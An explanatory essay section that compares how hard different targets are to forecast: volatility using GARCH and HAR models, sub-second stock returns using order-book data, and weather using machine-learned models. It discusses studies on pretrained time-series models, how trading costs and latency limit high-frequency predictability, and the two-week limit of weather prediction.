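Some targets are much easier to forecast than monthly returns, and comparing them with monthly returns helps show which causes of difficulty matter most. Volatility comes from the same prices and traders as returns, yet past prices predict it quite well. Returns over the next few seconds are also fairly predictable for anyone with fast data on orders and trades. Weather differs from returns in almost every respect, so we learn less about any one cause from comparing the two.

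### Volatility clustering

Volatility is the typical size of returns, whatever their direction. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot described its main pattern in 1963: "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign". Small changes also tend to follow small ones. Economists call this pattern volatility clustering.

The best-known model of it is GARCH(1,1), which Tim Bollerslev published in 1986, building on work by Robert Engle. It forecasts tomorrow's variance from today's return and today's variance forecast:

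$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha\, r_t^2 + \beta\, \sigma^2_t$$

Here $r_t$ is today's return, ignoring its tiny average, and $\sigma^2_t$ is the variance the model forecast for today. The coefficients $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are estimated from past data. With returns in percent, realistic values for a share are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. The long-run variance is then $0.02/(1 - 0.08 - 0.90) = 1$, so the share typically moves 1% a day.

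Suppose the model forecast a variance of 1 for today and the share fell by 3%. The forecast for tomorrow is

$$0.02 + 0.08 \times 9 + 0.90 \times 1 = 1.64$$

The square root of 1.64 is 1.28, so the typical move has risen from 1% to 1.28%. A 3% gain would have had the same effect, while a day with no change would have lowered the figure to 0.96%. If nothing else happens, the forecast drifts back toward 1%. Because $\alpha + \beta = 0.98$, the excess variance shrinks by 2% a day and takes about 34 trading days to halve. The forecaster cannot tell from this calculation whether the share will rise or fall tomorrow.

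### How accurate volatility forecasts are

Nobody can observe a day's volatility directly, which makes the forecasts hard to score. One option is to compare them with the squared daily return, but a share with a volatility of 1% can easily move 0.1% one day and 2% the next. Even if the GARCH equation above were exactly true and the forecaster knew its coefficients, the R² against squared returns would be only

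$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1 - \beta^2 - 2\alpha\beta} = \frac{0.0064}{0.046} \approx 14\%$$

Realized variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day, is a better measure of volatility. A US trading day has 78 five-minute intervals. If returns were normally distributed and volatility were constant within each day, the same forecast would score about 93% against realized variance computed from these intervals. The score is higher because the target contains much less measurement error, not because the forecast is better.

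Real volatility also changes in ways that past prices don't reveal, so actual scores are lower. The standard benchmark is the HAR (heterogeneous autoregressive) model, published by the economist Fulvio Corsi in 2009. It uses linear regression to predict tomorrow's volatility from average volatility over the last day, week and month. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) tested Log-HAR, a version based on logarithms, on 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. Log-HAR's forecasts explained 52% of the variation in volatility one day ahead, 28.5% five days ahead and 6% 22 days ahead.

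These figures slightly overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because the regression behind them corrects any steady bias in the forecasts after the fact. Each figure is for volatility on a single day, which for the 6% is about a month ahead. Even that 6% is more than ten times the R² of 0.43% that Campbell and Thompson found for monthly market returns.

### Machine learning against three averages

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether machine learning forecasts volatility better than HAR. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, 2022) found that it does for large US companies, even when both use the same three averages as inputs. The gains were larger at longer horizons, and extra inputs helped the machine learning models more than they helped HAR.

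In *HARd to Beat*, Audrino and Chassot (2024) found no such advantage on 1,445 US stocks when the only inputs were past volatility and the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. They think many earlier studies put HAR at a disadvantage by refitting it too rarely or on too little data. One study refitted it only every 250 days, but HAR's accuracy drops noticeably even with two days between refits. This explanation may not apply to Christensen and colleagues, who don't state how often they refitted their HAR models.

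Brini's comparison is more recent and includes nine pretrained time-series models. It scores variance forecasts with a measure called QLIKE:

$$\frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}} - \log\frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}} - 1$$

A perfect forecast scores zero. A forecast of half the actual variance scores 0.31 and one of twice the actual variance scores 0.19, so the measure penalizes underestimates more heavily. That suits risk management, where underestimating volatility usually costs more than overestimating it.

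| Model | Average error relative to Log-HAR, one day ahead |
|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers (pretrained) | −1.6% |
| TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) | −0.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt, small (pretrained) | +5.7% |
| Lag-Llama (pretrained) | +53.5% |
| LSTM trained on each asset | +4.7% |
| Feedforward network trained on each asset | +14.2% |
| Boosted decision trees trained on each asset | +17.1% |

Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest of the pretrained models, was the only one to beat Log-HAR at all three horizons. Its advantage at one and five days disappeared when Brini corrected every model for forecasting too low a variance on average. An investor who adjusts a portfolio to keep its volatility constant would have gained about 0.02% of wealth a year, before trading costs, by switching from Log-HAR to Tiny Time Mixers. A perfect forecast would have been worth 0.46%.

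The networks trained on single assets had only 1,000 days of data each, which may explain part of their poor results. But such different models performed about as well as a regression on three averages, so the inputs probably limit accuracy more than the choice of model does.

Upadhyay also used pretrained models to forecast volatility in the same two futures markets where they had failed to forecast returns. Over five minutes, the Moirai model beat HAR by 3% on the Nasdaq-100 and 2% on the S&P 500. A simple weighted average of past squared returns, which was already part of Moirai's input, beat HAR by 4.5% and 3%. So volatility is easier to forecast than returns, even with very simple methods.

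### Why a volatility forecast doesn't remove the volatility

Traders who expect a large move but don't know its direction have no reason to buy or sell the share today, so they don't make the move happen early. They can trade on the forecast in the options market instead. For example, a pair of options can together pay the size of tomorrow's move in a 100-dollar share, whichever way it goes. If the share's volatility is 2% a day and returns are normally distributed, the average payment is about 1.60 dollars. If the market expects a volatility of only 1.5%, the pair sells for about 1.20 dollars, and traders with the better forecast will buy it until the price is close to 1.60. Their buying removes the profit from the forecast, but the share's volatility is still about 2% a day.

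A forecast of volatility changes the price of a contract on volatility much more than it changes the volatility itself. Similarly, the price of Samuelson's wheat can fall predictably after a bad harvest while the futures price stays the same. Small improvements in volatility forecasts can still matter to option traders. Pollok (2022), in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, found it hard to beat the standard models for S&P 500 companies, but slightly better forecasts noticeably raised the returns of a hypothetical options strategy.

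Volatility forecasts can affect volatility. An investor who aims for a volatility of 20% a year will halve their stock holdings if the forecast rises from 20% to 40%. If many investors do this at once, their sales may push prices down and make the market more volatile, which would make the forecast look right. This kind of trading doesn't make volatility unpredictable from past data.

Volatility is easier to forecast than returns, even though both are calculated from the same price records, so a lack of data on news can't be the whole reason returns are so hard to forecast.

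### Returns over the next few seconds

Over very short periods, even the direction of returns is fairly predictable. Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues studied 101 large US stocks over 2019 and 2020 in *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?* (2022). They used the record of trades and the top of the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. The top of the book shows the bid, which is the highest price a buyer offers, and the ask, which is the lowest price a seller will accept.

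If buyers want 2,000 shares at the bid and sellers offer only 200 at the ask, the price is more likely to rise, because it takes a much smaller order to push it up than down. The most useful inputs were the recent balance between purchases and sales, recent returns, and the imbalance between bids and asks in the order book. The strongest signals came from the last tenth of a second.

For the median stock, the out-of-sample R² was about 10% for returns over five seconds and 4% over 30 seconds. The five-second forecasts got the direction right about 64% of the time. Similarly, *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022) reports that deep learning models could predict returns for most of the stocks studied up to 50 order book updates ahead.

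The large amount of data helps with forecasting at very short horizons. Intel's shares alone had about 135,000 trades and 630,000 quote updates a day. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues could therefore fit a new model each day using only data from the previous five days, so it mattered less if the relation they were modeling changed over the years. Penalized linear regression, random forests and neural networks gave similar results, but ordinary regression overfitted badly on some days.

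Part of the 10% may come from predicting whether the next trades will be purchases or sales, rather than how the quotes will move. The study measured returns from the midpoint between the bid and the ask to the average price of the trades that followed. Suppose the bid is $50.00 and the ask is $50.01. If the next few trades are all purchases at $50.01, the measured return is about 0.01%, even though neither quote has moved. Someone who predicted those purchases and bought at $50.01 would have gained nothing.

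This effect should be largest for cheap shares, because the minimum price step of one cent is a larger fraction of their price. The R² was 48% for Ford, whose shares cost about 8 dollars, and between 5% and 15% for most shares that cost around 100 dollars or more. Cheap shares may also be easier to forecast because more of their waiting orders are at the best prices, where the model's data include them. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with other definitions of the return, so the gap between bid and ask is probably not the whole explanation.

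### What a delay of ten milliseconds costs

The predictability disappears within three to five minutes. That fits Upadhyay's failure to forecast returns five minutes ahead, although those models used only prices and not the order book.

A trader also has very little time to use the forecast. For Intel, the R² for five-second returns fell from 14% with no delay to 2.5% with a delay of ten milliseconds. Trading firms have reportedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on microwave towers between New York and Chicago to save about half a millisecond.

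Aït-Sahalia and colleagues then gave the model one fact about the future, whether buyers or sellers would start more of the trades over the next five seconds. The R² for Intel rose from 14% to 27%, a direct measure of how much this one missing input improves the forecast. Even with this information, the model could not explain 73% of the variance.

An R² of 10% every five seconds would give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 360 if trading were free, by the formula in the section on trading. A ratio that high would normally suggest an error, but here trading costs explain why the pattern can persist. A 50-dollar share with a volatility of 30% a year typically moves about 1.4 cents in five seconds, and with an R² of 10% the forecastable part is typically about 0.4 cents. Buying at the ask and selling at the bid costs one cent a share if the two prices are one cent apart.

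Market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, can earn that cent instead of paying it. Forecasts help them decide when to cancel an offer that is about to lose money. Virtu Financial, a high-frequency trading firm, reported in 2014 that it had lost money on only one day out of 1,238. Its profits came from more than forecasting, but that record would be hard to achieve without some ability to predict the next trades.

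Grossman and Stiglitz's argument applies here on a scale of milliseconds. The pattern persists because exploiting it requires expensive equipment, and competition among the firms that have this equipment removes most of the pattern almost immediately. An investor who downloads the same data the next day can confirm the pattern but can't trade on it.

### Why machine learning works for weather

Weather forecasters start with a good estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Computers produce it by combining readings of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations around the world. Market forecasters have no comparable record of what every investor owns, knows and plans to do.

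The physics that turns today's weather into tomorrow's doesn't change, so a model can apply what it learns from a storm in 1985 to one in 2026, or from Canada to Siberia. ERA5, the archive that most machine-learned weather models train on, reconstructs the global weather for every hour since 1940. Models commonly use it on a grid of about a million points. The weather at nearby points and hours is strongly correlated, but the archive still contains far more examples than a century of monthly returns.

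A typical model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. It then uses its own prediction as an input for the next step, as Wan's network did with the laser data, and reaches ten days after 40 steps.

These models have become part of everyday forecasting. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the world's leading physics-based models, began operating a machine-learned model alongside it. ECMWF reported that the new model was more accurate on many measures, by up to 20%. In July 2025 it added a version that produces many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. Google reported in November 2025 that its WeatherNext 2 model beat its predecessor on 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable and forecast length, up to 15 days ahead, though this figure doesn't measure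 the size of the improvement.

A common test of weather forecasts measures how well predicted pressure patterns about five kilometers up correlate with the actual ones. The test first subtracts the normal pattern for the time of year from both, so predicting the usual seasonal changes doesn't improve the score. In the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, the correlation for leading models stays above 0.8 for forecasts up to roughly a week ahead, which corresponds to an R² above 64%.

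Machine-learned weather models are weaker in conditions outside their training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several leading machine-learned models. A physics-based model uses laws that hold even in conditions that have never occurred, while a neural network has to extrapolate from past weather. As the climate warms, more weather will fall outside the range of the training data.

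### The two-week limit

Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is no better than the average for that date. In a 2019 study, the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and his colleagues estimated that the practical limit for forecasting day-to-day weather outside the tropics is about ten days and the theoretical limit about two weeks. Making the starting errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts by no more than five days.

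Vonich and Hakim questioned the two-week limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, until its forecasts matched the weather of 2020 as closely as possible. The forecasts then showed skill beyond 30 days. But the adjustments relied on the later weather, which real forecasters don't know in advance. Starting another model from the same conditions cut its errors by at most 21%, compared with 86% for GraphCast at ten days, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The result is weak evidence that real forecasts could pass the two-week limit.

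### Four targets compared

| | Monthly market return | Volatility, one day ahead | Return over five seconds | Weather, one week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical R² | below 1% | about 50% | about 10% | about 60% |
| Inputs observed | Few, since most of the news comes later | Partly, through recent volatility | Partly, for traders with fast data | Mostly |
| Relation stable | Doubtful | Fairly | Long enough to refit daily | Yes |
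| Amount of data | 1,200 months in a century | Thousands of days per asset | Hundreds of thousands of records a day | Decades of global data |
| Response to forecasts | Traders remove most of the pattern | Option prices adjust, but most of the volatility remains | Fast traders remove most of it in milliseconds | None |

(The scores come from different tests, so only the large differences between them mean much.)

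Having plenty of data is not enough to forecast returns well, or the pretrained models would have done better. Good inputs are not enough either if competitors have them too, as the effect of a ten-millisecond delay shows. Volatility is far more predictable than monthly returns, even though its forecasts rely on incomplete inputs and a moderate amount of data. Traders' response to forecasts therefore seems to be the main reason the direction of returns is hard to predict, though the table can't separate the causes completely.

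A freeze in Florida can destroy much of the orange crop, and meteorologists can often predict one. Their forecast doesn't change the temperature, but it immediately raises the price of orange juice futures. Richard Roll found in *Orange Juice and Weather* (1984) that changes in the futures price even helped predict the errors in the official temperature forecasts. Someone with the official forecast could prepare for the frost but would usually be too late to profit from it by trading futures.

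### Questions to ask about a new target

R-bloggers' *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* gives three conditions that make something predictable: forecasters understand what drives it, they have enough data, and their forecasts don't affect it. Electricity demand usually meets all three, while exchange rates meet only the data condition. *Why does forecasting fail?* adds two more factors, whether the future resembles the past and how much of the variation can't be explained.

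For any new target, a forecaster should first check how accurate a naive forecast is. Electricity demand at 6 p.m. tomorrow will probably be close to demand at 6 p.m. today, so a model that is accurate to within 5% may be no better than repeating today's figure.

A forecast's accuracy also depends on which inputs are available when it is made. Demand depends heavily on tomorrow's temperature, which weather forecasts predict well, whereas an airline's share price depends on tomorrow's oil price, for which there is no good forecast.

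The number of records can make a data set look larger than it is. Ten years of hourly demand contain 87,600 readings but only ten winters, which is plenty of data for learning the daily cycle but little for learning about extreme cold. To check whether the relation is stable, a forecaster can fit the model to the early years and test whether it stays as accurate in the later ones.

Finally, a forecast can become wrong if people act on it. Electricity prices often peak predictably in the evening, when demand is high and solar panels produce little. Because electricity is expensive to store, traders can't easily buy it at noon and sell it at 7 p.m., so the pattern lasts. Batteries make that trade possible. As companies install more of them, charging raises the noon price and discharging lowers the evening price, so a model trained on earlier years will overestimate the evening peak.
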